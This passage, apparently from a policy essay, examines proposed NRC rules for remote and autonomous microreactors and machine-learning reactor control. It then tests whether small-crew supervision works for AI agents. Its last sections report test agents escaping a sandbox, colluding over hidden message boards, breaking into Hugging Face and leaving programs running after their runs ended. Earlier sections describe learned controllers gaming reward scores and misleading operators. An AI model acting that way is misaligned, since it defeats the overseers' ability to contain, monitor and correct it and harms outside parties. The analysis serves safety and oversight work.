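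This test is much shorter than Part 53's five conditions for a self-reliant plant. Part 53 requires that credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, whereas the proposed definition of an operator-independent facility covers only actions that the plant needs. The NRC considers harmful errors elsewhere in the proposal, for example in deciding where its control room design requirement applies, and an applicant may also have to cover some errors in its accident analysis. Still, a plant that never needs operators to act could qualify for the lighter licence even if its operators could damage it.

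The dose limit also covers only people outside the site. An accident like the one at SL-1 could kill workers without exposing the public to more than 1 rem.

The proposal is stricter than Part 53 on crew size. Human factors analysis would have to support every plant's staffing plan, including at plants that don't depend on their operators, and the owner would need a licence amendment to change the plan. The NRC would still approve the examinations for generally licensed operators, but it would inspect their training programme without approving it in advance. Owners would not need a simulator that copies the whole plant.

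The NRC recognises that "very long periods may elapse" before an operator at some of these plants has to adjust the reactor by hand. This is the problem Bainbridge described. Each owner would design its own programme for keeping operators in practice, but a general duty to stay proficient will help only if the programme includes realistic, unfamiliar faults.

In its proposals on drug and alcohol testing, the NRC warns that small crews at remote sites may be more prone to groupthink. It suggests that people elsewhere could watch a crew by video to help spot impairment. The same reasoning would support an independent observer for the crew's technical decisions, but the NRC doesn't propose one in its section on operators.

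### What the rule would allow without people on site

Part 57 would allow a control room outside the site boundary and remote monitoring over a wireless link. The proposed definition of remote operation is close to the one NRC staff already used.

The proposed meaning of autonomous operation is less clear. The NRC describes it as running "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input", in normal operation and in accidents. Taken literally, this would exclude a reactor whose software turns its control drums, because the software is an active control system. A reactor that followed demand through temperature feedback alone would qualify. The NRC may not intend such a narrow meaning, because it also says that a design's active equipment would help determine what has to be done or monitored. Its staff's 2024 definition allowed for automatic control.

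An applicant might be able to settle the question itself, because Part 57 would let applicants redefine many of the rule's terms if their safety analysis supported the change.

The proposed rule would require stronger evidence for some features than for others. Applicants would have to demonstrate compliance with the six design attributes through analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or some combination of these. For remote or autonomous operation, they would have to describe the relevant design features. For remote operation or monitoring, they would also have to submit a plan for carrying it out. The preamble doesn't set a minimum reliability for the data link or a minimum time that a reactor must be able to manage without it. A reviewer could ask about both, but an applicant would not know in advance what would be acceptable.

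The NRC expects some sites to have no staff present. Their owners would have to check their stock of more highly enriched fuel at least every six months instead of once a year. An owner might also avoid needing a physical security programme by showing that an attack would cause an offsite dose below the NRC's older siting limits of 25 rem, even if nobody responded. Cyber security requirements would depend on the consequences of an attack. This approach makes sense for radiation, but it gives little weight to an attack that leaves a town without heating.

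### What the NRC asked about autonomy

The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry and the NRC". Although the proposed rule would already allow both, the agency asked the public whether it should. Its questions on autonomy, and two others that bear on it, were:

- Should the NRC allow remote and autonomous operation at plants where an accident would have low consequences?
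- What further requirements or guidance, if any, would reviewers need to assess it quickly?
- How should an applicant determine whether a credible operator or maintenance error could take the dose above the limit?
- How far should guidance treat the single failure criterion as a desirable feature of a design instead of a limit on approval?

Under the single failure criterion, a safety system must still work after any one component fails. The criterion matters for automated plants because engineers usually meet it by installing duplicates, and two copies of the same software can fail in the same way at the same time.

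### Evidence about reactors and evidence about control

The NRC based its case for lighter rules mostly on what reactors can release and how they cool. It compared fuel quantities across designs and reviewed published studies, preliminary safety evaluations and environmental documents. It concluded that many microreactors and other advanced designs can shed decay heat passively for long periods without operators. It also relied on its experience with research reactors, which have similar power levels and are often in populated areas.

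This evidence supports the claim that accidents at these reactors would do limited harm to the public, but it is much weaker support for running them unattended. US research reactors have a licensed operator at the controls while they run, so their safety record partly reflects the work of those operators. The NRC's discussion of remote and autonomous operation cites no trial of a remote operator, no test of a control system that ran a reactor unaided, and no record of how often such a system needed help.

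The NRC would reply that it doesn't need those tests if the reactor stays safe whatever the controls do. That is a good argument for a plant that meets the dose limit with a true worst-case release. But when the agency explains in the same document why every reactor needs a full licence, it warns that poor control of a chain reaction can cause rapid increases in radiation, temperature and pressure. Even if analysis of the consequences shows that these increases would not harm the neighbours, only tests of the control system can show how often they would happen.

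### The states' objections and the case for the rule

The attorneys general of New Mexico, California and seven other states and the District of Columbia opposed much of the proposal. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they welcome new ways to license reactors but call many of the designs "largely untested and experimental". They object mainly that each applicant could choose its own definitions, quality assurance programme and design standards, which would leave states and the public with few fixed benchmarks for judging whether a design is safe enough. They argue that the NRC should slow down if it doesn't yet know enough to write specific criteria for each type of reactor.

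None of the seven legal failings the states list in their introduction is specifically about remote or autonomous operation. But their complaint about benchmarks applies to it well, because the dose and fuel limits are numerical while the proposal has no comparable measure for a control system or a remote centre. The states also point out that their residents would be the first to respond to a release. Responding would be harder if the site had no staff to meet the fire brigade, explain what had happened or show them where it was safe to go.

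The states object to other parts of the rule as well. The NRC would exempt qualifying projects from the usual environmental reviews, and the states consider this exemption illegal. They also say the agency counted the savings to industry but not the costs to states, and didn't explain how a manufacturer, a builder and an operator would share liability for an accident. Liability would be hard to divide if one manufacturer's software caused trouble at reactors belonging to several owners.

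Supporters argue that the rule would match the requirements to the hazard. Stakeholders told the NRC that it should regulate reactors with small accident doses much as it regulates research reactors, with suitable changes. They also wanted a predictable process for reactors that could serve remote communities, military bases and disaster areas. The NRC estimates that the rule would save industry and the agency $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate, mainly by reducing requests for exemptions.

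The supporters are right that it makes little sense to apply rules for a 1,000-megawatt plant to a reactor that could never release much radioactivity. The states' objection is stronger where the rule relies on standardisation. If the NRC approves a poor remote-operation plan for one reactor, other applicants can copy it. An applicant could also ask the agency to treat design matters and standard operating programmes as settled for later applications, which would leave less room to challenge them. According to *Proposed Part 57*, a summary on the NRC's website, a single construction permit could cover many sites, including some in population centres.

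The NRC normally responds to comments when it issues a final rule, so the states had no reply as of autumn 2026. The agency could address much of their concern about autonomy without abandoning the rule, for example by requiring a minimum period of supervised operation before the staff leave and a public count of how often people had to step in. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards went further in 2022 and opposed unsupervised operation altogether.

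### Ten reactors and one operator

The NRC sets no limit on how many reactors one person may watch, but it gives no general permission to watch a fleet, so an owner would have to justify the arrangement in its staffing plan. If ten reactors have ten licences, reviewers should check whether the same person appears in all ten plans. Each plan could look adequate by itself even if nobody had considered what happens when all ten reactors need that person at once.

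Suppose one operator in a remote centre oversees ten identical microreactors in ten towns, and each unit develops a software fault about once in 1,000 years. If the faults are independent, the fleet has one about every 100 years, and two at once would be extremely rare. If the fault is in code that all ten share, it occurs only about once in 1,000 years but affects all ten units at once. The average number of faults per reactor is the same in both cases, but a shared fault gives the operator ten times as much work at once.

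A lost data link is the easier case. If the centre's link fails and stays down, each reactor shuts itself down after 30 minutes. The operator can't intervene, but doesn't need to for safety if the reactors cool themselves. The difficulty is restarting them. If it takes 20 minutes to check and restart each reactor, the last town gets its power back 3 hours and 20 minutes after restarts begin. If each reactor needs a visit, and three teams can each visit one site a day, the last town gets its power back on the fourth day.

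A shared software fault is harder. Suppose that an update makes the control software read the coolant as too cold, so all ten reactors slowly turn their control drums outward. In the simple model of temperature feedback from the previous section, the core settles at a new temperature where feedback cancels the added reactivity:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta\rho}{|\alpha|}$$

If reactivity falls by 5 parts in 100,000 for each degree the core warms, adding 5 parts in 10,000 each minute warms the core by about 10 degrees a minute. If the drums can add 2 parts in 100 in total, the core ends up 400 degrees hotter after 40 minutes.

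If the operator takes 4 minutes to realise what is happening and 2 minutes to shut down each reactor, the fifth reactor shuts down after 14 minutes and the sixth after 16. If important equipment is damaged once the core is 150 degrees too hot, the sixth shutdown is just too late. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Largest temperature rise | Reactors damaged |
|---|---|---|
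| One operator shuts the reactors down one at a time | 240 degrees | 5 |
| One operator sends a single command to all ten | 60 degrees | 0 |
| Nobody responds, but a mechanical stop limits the drums to 5 parts in 1,000 | 100 degrees | 0 |
| Nobody responds, and the drums can turn fully | 400 degrees | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the number of operators is only one factor. The mechanical stop works even if the data link has failed too. A separate protection system at each site, with its own sensors and different software, would also shut down all ten reactors in time. A single shutdown command for the whole fleet is almost as good while the link works, but an attacker or a careless operator could use it to cut power to ten towns.

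Damaged equipment wouldn't necessarily cause a release. If it did, ten reactors could each give somebody a dose just below 1 rem and still meet the limit, because the NRC applies the limit to each reactor separately. Emergency services would then have to deal with ten incidents on the same day.

The proposal covers part of this problem. Applicants would have to analyse how reactors at the same site could affect one another and specify what any shared safety equipment must do. As the NRC describes it, this requirement applies to a site or a plant, so it might not cover a control centre or software package serving ten distant sites. Another provision could make a shared fault more likely, because owners could, under certain conditions, adopt an NRC-approved change to a factory-built design without amending their own licences.

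That provision would help get a safety fix to every reactor quickly. An owner could reduce the risk by updating one reactor first and waiting a month before updating the rest. This would catch faults that show up early, but not one triggered only by a particular date or a rare combination of readings. The staffing plan could then include a test in which one operator manages ten simulated reactors that all have the same fault. NuScale's crews managed an event that affected all twelve modules, but they had no deadline for shutting them down.

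### Canada and the United Kingdom

Neither Canada nor the United Kingdom has a fixed staffing table like the American one. Canadian regulations require a licensee to have enough qualified workers to carry out the licensed work safely, and the regulator expects the licensee to support its minimum staffing with analysis. The closest Canadian precedent is the SLOWPOKE-2 licence, which lets people leave a running reactor unattended but does not support sharing one operator among ten reactors.

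In the United Kingdom, a standard condition of a nuclear site licence requires suitably qualified people for work that could affect safety, and authorised people to control and supervise it where appropriate. The condition doesn't set a number of operators per reactor, so a developer could propose one supervisor for several reactors, but would have to justify it in the safety case for its own sites. Approval for one reactor elsewhere would be of limited help, since the hard question is how that supervisor would handle faults at all the reactors at once.

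## Machine learning as the reactor's controller

Some researchers want to replace part of a reactor's conventional control software with a neural network that learns from data how to run the reactor. Engineers can't test such a network rule by rule, because it has no written rules. The case for a smaller crew would then hold only if the plant stays safe when the network is wrong and the network's mistakes don't create more work than a few people can handle.

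### Advice, control and protection

The risk depends on the network's job. The safest job is advising operators, who then decide what to do. Researchers at Purdue University in Indiana built an example for PUR-1, a low-power research reactor and the first in the US that the NRC licensed to run on fully digital instruments and controls. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models that use live data to track the reactor. Some are physics calculations and others learn from data. Together they estimate conditions that no sensor measures and forecast the reactor's behaviour over the next ten seconds. The system also has a chatbot that answers questions using the reactor's logs and technical documents, but an operator still moves the control rods.

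A network could also control the reactor's power within limits, while separate equipment remains able to trip the reactor. Or it could take over protection and decide when to trip. Protection is the hardest job to justify giving to a network, because a network that failed to recognise an accident would leave the reactor running through it. Using a network would also add little, since conventional equipment is already good at comparing a temperature with a fixed limit.

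An AI system that only gives advice can still affect the reactor if the advice is bad. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often. Some of those trips also trip the reactor, which puts extra demands on its safety systems.

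### How a network learns to turn the drums

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to get a high score. For a microreactor with control drums, the training goes roughly like this:

1. A simulator gives the network the reactor's current power, the power that customers want and the position of the drums.
2. The network chooses how far to turn the drums.
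3. The simulator calculates what the reactor does next, and the training software scores the result.
4. The software adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

A simple score for each step might be:

$$r = -\frac{|P - P_{\text{target}}|}{P_0} - c\,|\Delta\theta|$$

P is the reactor's power, P₀ is its full power, Δθ is the angle the drums turn, and c is the weight the designers give to wear on the motors. The network learns to follow demand without turning the drums more than it has to. Nothing in this score discourages a trip or an overheated spot in the core, so the designers have to add a penalty for each outcome they want to avoid.

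*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a controller for a microreactor design inspired by Westinghouse's eVinci. It used a detailed simulation to train a faster approximate model, then trained the controller on that model. Training took about an hour, and the finished network chose drum positions in about 0.025 seconds. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, the controller broke a limit on uneven power around the core at some stages of the fuel's life.

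A learned controller could also operate equipment other than drums. The one in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) manages the core's inlet and outlet temperatures by adjusting the reactor's power and the pumps.

### What the experiments found

Researchers usually compare a learned controller with a PID controller, a standard device that corrects an error according to its size, how long it has lasted and how quickly it is changing. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on a simulated microreactor that had to follow changing demand. The learned controller had smaller errors during short changes in power. It also did better when the researchers added random noise to the power readings, and it moved the drums less.

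The PID controller was more accurate over 300 minutes, which is long enough for xenon building up in the fuel to have a large effect. The learned controller stayed within 1 percent, although the researchers had trained it only on short runs. The simulation treats the whole core as a single point, so it can't show one side getting hotter than the other, which matters when a controller can turn each drum separately. A single network failed to learn to turn the drums separately while keeping the core symmetrical, and the researchers needed several cooperating networks.

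A PID controller with fixed settings is also a fairly weak baseline. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) lists several studies in which learned controllers followed demand better than such controllers, but engineers can adjust a PID controller's settings as the power changes. They can also use a physics model to plan ahead. *GURU* (2026) describes a prototype that plans control drum movements this way. At each step, it simulates many possible sequences of movements and scores them on power, temperature and smoothness. It can anticipate slow effects if its model includes them, and an engineer can inspect that model.

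Experiments on real hardware are newer and much more limited. *ISNPS Tech Report 106*, from the University of New Mexico, describes a test of whether a trained network could run on an industrial controller of the kind used in factories. The network ran the start-up of a simulated microreactor and kept the control rods within 0.7 percent of their target positions.

In July 2026, researchers tested a learned controller on a real reactor, PUR-1 in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia sent commands to the reactor. The team first used an ordinary digital control loop and then a reinforcement-learning model. The system held the power steady by moving an auxiliary rod, and nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand. The announcement doesn't report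 how long the test lasted, how large the errors were or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary loop.

The auxiliary rod has only a small effect on the chain reaction, and its equipment is separate from the reactor's own control system. Theos and colleagues explain that data leave that system through a one-way link, so the outside models can't send commands back. PUR-1 also makes very little heat. In an earlier experiment, the water near the top of its pool warmed only about 0.2°C an hour. So the test showed that a learned controller can adjust a real chain reaction from another state, but not that it can manage a hot core whose temperature changes the reaction.

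*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compares a learned controller with a PID controller on a real fusion device, which holds hot plasma in place with magnets. In each of seven runs, the PID controller held the plasma's height for a tenth of a second, and the learned controller then took over for the next tenth. Both were accurate to within millimetres, and the learned controller used less voltage, but the comparison covers only 0.7 seconds of each controller's operation. In earlier simulations, adding a conventional correction for persistent errors helped the learned controller cope with differences between the model it trained on and the plant it controlled.

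Differences between a simulator and a real reactor could be large. Theos and colleagues compared their models' predictions of PUR-1's power with measurements over two cycles from start-up to shutdown and found an average difference of 9.2 percent. A controller that sees live measurements can correct much of an error like that, but a 1 percent error in a simulator is weak evidence that the same controller would achieve 1 percent on a real core.

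The experiments mostly measured how well a controller follows a target, which conventional software already does well. Even if a controller followed demand perfectly, a microreactor would still need people on site for jobs such as repairs and restarts after unexplained trips.

### The regulators' positions

The three regulators' 2024 paper sets out principles and has no legal force. The regulators sort AI uses by how much harm a failure could do and how much a person checks the output before it takes effect. They put AI-optimised control and protection algorithms in the most demanding group, where a failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check the output.

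The regulators wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". This is a serious obstacle at a nuclear plant, where the risk analysis normally needs a failure rate for every important part. They also considered most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They suggested getting that assurance from the rest of the plant, for example by having conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. They also recommended using the simplest suitable technology, and warned that the consequences of failure could make AI very hard to justify in some applications.

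The NRC has separately looked for places where its own rules and guidance don't fit AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, said the current regulations were flexible enough to adapt. The review still found eight groups of possible gaps. According to the NRC, these include guidance that implies a person will do a task by hand, start-up testing programmes that may leave out AI, and periodic testing and monitoring. Another concerns control room guidance, which covers how to keep the air breathable and the radiation low for the crew. At an autonomous plant, it might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

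According to its *Super Intelligence* page, the NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term refers to the same technologies, so an applicant with a learned controller still has to work from the existing rules. The proposed Part 57 doesn't make clear how such a controller would be treated, because its definition of autonomous operation is unclear about active control systems of any kind.

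### The argument from a separate protection system

Supporters of learned control can answer the regulators' main worry without explaining the network's decisions. They can add a simple, conventional protection system that trips the reactor when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. If that system works, the reactor shuts down and cools itself regardless of why or how often the network makes mistakes. The accident analysis then needs a failure rate for the protection system, which engineers know how to estimate, but not for the network.

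This is a strong argument, and the PUR-1 test followed it. Idaho National Laboratory says that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say". But the argument holds only if the protection system has its own sensors, those sensors measure whatever could do damage, and the network has no way to change the limits or block a trip. A system that measures only total power would not detect that a network had turned the drums unevenly and overheated one side of the core.

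The network also mustn't be able to outrun the protection. The highest temperature rise is roughly:

$$\Delta T_{\text{peak}} \approx \Delta T_{\text{trip}} + r\,\tau$$

Here ΔT_trip is the rise that triggers the trip, r is how fast the core is warming, and τ is the delay before the drums shut the reactor down. Suppose the trip comes at 50 degrees above normal and the delay is 30 seconds. If the core warms by 10 degrees a minute, the rise stops at about 55 degrees. If faster drums let it warm by 100 degrees a minute, the rise reaches about 100 degrees. Mechanically limiting the drums' speed would therefore protect the core better than training the network further.

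Some designs also filter the network's commands before they reach the equipment. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, describes a system in which fixed rules limit the available actions. A learned model then forecasts the result of each action, and the system rules out any predicted to break a safety limit. The fixed rules are useful protection, but the second check is weaker because the learned model could be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions that cause the controller to make mistakes.

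A learned controller can also use equipment in ways its designers didn't expect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which a controller for a fusion device steadied the plasma with magnet coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. At a reactor, an applicant would have to list every piece of equipment the network can control, including pumps and valves, and show that the protection system covers all of it.

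The separate protection system supports the claim that the reactor can reach a safe state without help, but it provides much less evidence about how often the network will need help or whether operators will see an accurate picture of the plant.

### A controller that keeps causing trips

A network could stay within every safety limit and still trip the reactor every few days, and a badly chosen score could teach it to do so. Suppose the score takes off one point for each minute that the power is off target, and 60 points for a trip. The network can raise the power slowly or quickly:

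| | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes off target | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of a trip | None | 1 in 100 |
| Average points lost | 5 | 2.6 |
| Trips a year, at ten changes a day | 0 | About 36 |

Training would favour the fast change unless the designers raised the trip penalty above 300 points, and they might not know to do so until the reactor started tripping.

Frequent trips are also a safety problem. In this example, if passive cooling fails after one trip in 10,000, a reactor that trips once a year would have a cooling failure about once in 10,000 years. At 36 trips a year, it would have one about every 280 years. The network's failure rate therefore matters to safety, because it affects how often the plant needs its protection.

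The trips would also undo the case for fewer staff. If a technician had to visit after each unexplained trip, one reactor would need 36 visits a year, and an owner with 20 reactors would need about two a day. The owner could limit the problem by having conventional software take over after the second trip in a month. The reactor would then follow demand a little less closely until engineers found the cause.

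### A controller that misleads the operators

The protection system reads its own sensors, but the operators may be looking at estimates from a learned model. The Purdue system, for example, uses the positions of the control rods to draw a three-dimensional map of the neutrons in PUR-1's core. Theos and colleagues found that the learned map differed from the detailed simulation by 3.6 percent on average, but by up to 70 percent in some places, mostly where there were few neutrons. The average error against measurements from gold foils in the reactor was about 18 percent. Because the map looks smooth and detailed, an operator may not know which parts are reliable.

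The Purdue system also uses its physics model to estimate the reactor's state when the link to the sensors drops out, until the readings return. This is better than a frozen display if the screen marks the value as an estimate. Otherwise, an operator could see a normal value while the reactor's actual state was different.

Software that looks for suspicious readings can help, but it raises false alarms. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate that Theos and colleagues use as an example, a system that checked one reading a second would raise about three a minute. They propose adding a margin and counting alarms over time, which makes sense but delays warnings of real faults. Chatzidakis notes that having too little data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such detectors learn.

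A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump slowly loses flow, the network may keep adjusting the drums so that the power looks steady, and the operators may notice only when the drums cannot turn any further. Any automatic controller can do this, but with a conventional one an engineer can calculate where the drums should be and set an alarm for when their actual position differs.

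The regulators warn that operators who come to trust a network as they trust today's predictable instruments may stop checking it and so no longer be an effective backup. A separate screen showing raw readings from the protection system's sensors would be a cheap safeguard, but it would help only if operators had practised noticing when the two screens show different readings.

### The same network at every site

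If all the reactors monitored from one remote centre run copies of the same neural network, the copies will respond the same way to the same conditions. The three regulators warn that AI systems installed at several reactors could all fail from a common cause.

Suppose a certain kind of storm has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a demand pattern that makes the network trip its reactor. With 20 reactors, the average is 0.2 trips per storm. If the reactors behaved independently, the operator would almost never see more than two trips at once. With identical networks and the same demand pattern at every site, all 20 would trip together in one storm out of 100. Every protection system would have worked correctly, but one operator would have 20 towns without power.

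Training a different network for each site would only partly reduce the risk of a shared fault, because networks that learn from the same simulator can share its mistakes. Running some of the reactors on conventional software would reduce that risk more. Variety matters even more in the protection systems, because if they also shared a software fault, the fleet could lose control and protection at once.

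The regulators point out that earlier evidence of good performance can quickly become out of date when an AI system changes with new data. Theos and colleagues found that models that don't change also become unreliable if they were trained on old or simulated data and the plant moves outside the conditions they learned from. An owner therefore has to choose between a fixed network that slowly goes out of date and an updated one that needs new tests.

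### What an applicant would still have to supply

The first requirement is evidence that the protection system works no matter how badly the network behaves. An applicant could get this evidence by replacing the network with software that sends the most harmful commands the network's connections allow, and showing that the plant still trips and cools. Engineers wouldn't need to understand the network to run this test, and the result would still apply after retraining as long as the connections and equipment stayed the same.

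The applicant would also need a measured trip rate. If trips happen at random, a plant would have to run for three years without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one a year. Ten reactors could do it in about four months, but only if they met a realistic range of conditions, and four months of summer operation would provide little evidence about winter storms. Before the network controlled a reactor, it could run beside a conventional controller without sending commands, so that engineers could study the cases where the two disagreed.

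For the staffing plan, reviewers would want simulator tests in which the network fails in ways the operators don't expect, including wrong estimates on the displays and simultaneous trips at every reactor that one person watches. These tests could also answer a question the regulators' paper raises about how a person takes control from the AI and when the AI gets it back. The applicant would also have to state the range of conditions the network learned from, show how the plant detects that it has left that range, and explain what takes over then.

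Finally, the applicant should show that learning from data is worth the extra work. The strongest argument would be a fault that a learned controller handles safely and a conventional one can't, so that the reactor keeps running and nobody has to travel to it. None of these experiments has demonstrated that on a power reactor. Until one does, a developer can avoid most of this work by using a conventional controller, or by keeping one in charge and letting a network make small corrections. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* describes a version of the second approach for nuclear plants.

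## Whether the argument holds for people supervising AI agents

A learned controller at a reactor has one job and a short list of equipment it can move. An AI agent has much more freedom. It is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by using tools. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web and sends messages, often for hours before a person looks at the result. Companies already run far more agents than they could assign people to watch one by one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

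### Six premises

The nuclear case for a small crew comes down to six premises:

1. Nobody has to act quickly. In a design-basis event, a NuScale module cools itself for at least 72 hours.
2. One simple step puts a unit in a safe state. An operator who doesn't understand a module can trip it and leave it alone.
3. The applicant can list the demanding situations and simulate them.
4. The system that the applicant tests is the system that the owner runs. The NRC tied its approval of the crew of three to particular features of the plant.
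5. Failures that many units share stay within bounds. NuScale argues that each module's cooling works independently of the others.
6. Someone independent is watching, or nobody needs to be. The NRC let NuScale drop the engineer partly because no event at its plant requires immediate operator action.

Nuclear regulators rely on the first premise much more than the rest. Six simulator trials could not show that a crew rarely fails, but that matters little when a module can stay safe for three days without help. If agents can do serious harm within hours, the argument depends far more on the other five premises than it does at a reactor.

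### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent tries to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

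OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. Some looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for other agents on a server that supplied software packages. They also used that server to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the agents mainly wanted information about how the test was scored. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

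The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server, where they had begun leaving notes | An OpenAI team noticed both at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
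| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
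| 23–29 July | | OpenAI finished shutting down the main family of models involved |

Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

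### How long people have to act

A reactor's decay heat falls as soon as the reactor shuts down, so operators who respond late have less heat to deal with. But an agent that has gone wrong can gain more access the longer it runs. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Some of the harm is also permanent, because nobody can recall leaked private data.

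AI developers can reply that people don't need to act quickly if something outside the agent limits what it can do. A sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) would then serve the same purpose as NuScale's pool. This is the right kind of argument, and it works for some tasks. But a sandbox is less reliable than its failure rate in ordinary use suggests, because agents search for gaps in it.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in a sandbox. If ordinary use amounted to ten attempts a year, the flaw would be found about once in 10,000 years. Ten thousand agents making 100 attempts each would make a million attempts in one test and would almost certainly find it. One agent could then share the method with the rest.

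Part 53's test for a self-reliant plant doesn't cover deliberate damage. An equivalent test for AI agents would have to assume that something is looking for a way past the protection.

### What stopping an agent leaves behind

Ending an agent's run is as easy as tripping a reactor module, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. METR also found that some agents had set up programs to send information back to the message board after their own runs ended. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

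Finding everything that needs to be shut down can take time too. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main family of models, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. A NuScale crew, by contrast, always knows how many modules it has. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example if it is halfway through moving a company's customer records.

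OpenAI has since changed what should happen after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing a way to end a test when nobody answers, and tools to halt every run of a given type.

An hour is much less than the 13 hours the agents needed, but the change of default matters more than the speed. On 27 June, staff got an alert and linked it to agents using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing, which they could not have done because it was correct. NuScale similarly trains its operators to trip a module that confuses them.

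The rule will be harder to keep when pauses are more disruptive. If one agent in 10,000 caused a severe alert on a given day, a company with 30,000 agents would face three a day. Staff can tolerate that more easily in an internal test than in a service customers depend on, and every false alarm makes it more tempting to relax the rule.

### Listing the hard situations

Engineers can list what can go wrong at a reactor because the plant has a limited number of parts and its physics is well understood. No comparable list exists for AI agents with general tools and open-ended tasks. OpenAI called the July incident an outlier caused by an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents.

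Each of these conditions was familiar. ExploitGym had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Testers could have put a broken task on a list of hard conditions with little effort. Combinations are harder to cover, since 20 such conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

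An AI company could run 299 simulated trials in an afternoon, while NuScale would have needed about 150 days. But 299 trials without a failure would only show a failure rate below 1 percent, and the company needs a much lower rate because it runs so many agents. Showing that fewer than one run in a million goes badly wrong takes about 3 million clean runs, and even those provide little evidence about a condition that no tester included.

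### Testing one system and running another

OpenAI has a good defence of the agents its customers use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that running the models with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1 percent of the earlier rate.

That is reassuring about the coding product, but a test in one setting is a poor guide to another. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so testing only the products it planned to sell would have missed it. A hundredfold reduction can also leave some cases. If the share of runs that went out of bounds fell from one in 100 to one in 10,000, there would still be about three in every 30,000 runs.

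The NRC handled a similar problem by attaching conditions to NuScale's approval, and NuScale had to meet them again when it raised its modules' power. An approval for a small team supervising agents could likewise lapse whenever a company changed the model, its instructions, its tools or how long it may work unattended. Companies update models far more often than anyone raises a reactor's power, so they would have to automate much of the retesting.

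### Faults that spread between agents

A shared fault can make identical reactors fail together, but agents, unlike reactors, can also spread a fault by communicating. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model. When one of them found a way into part of Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

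One agent also acted as an organiser and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

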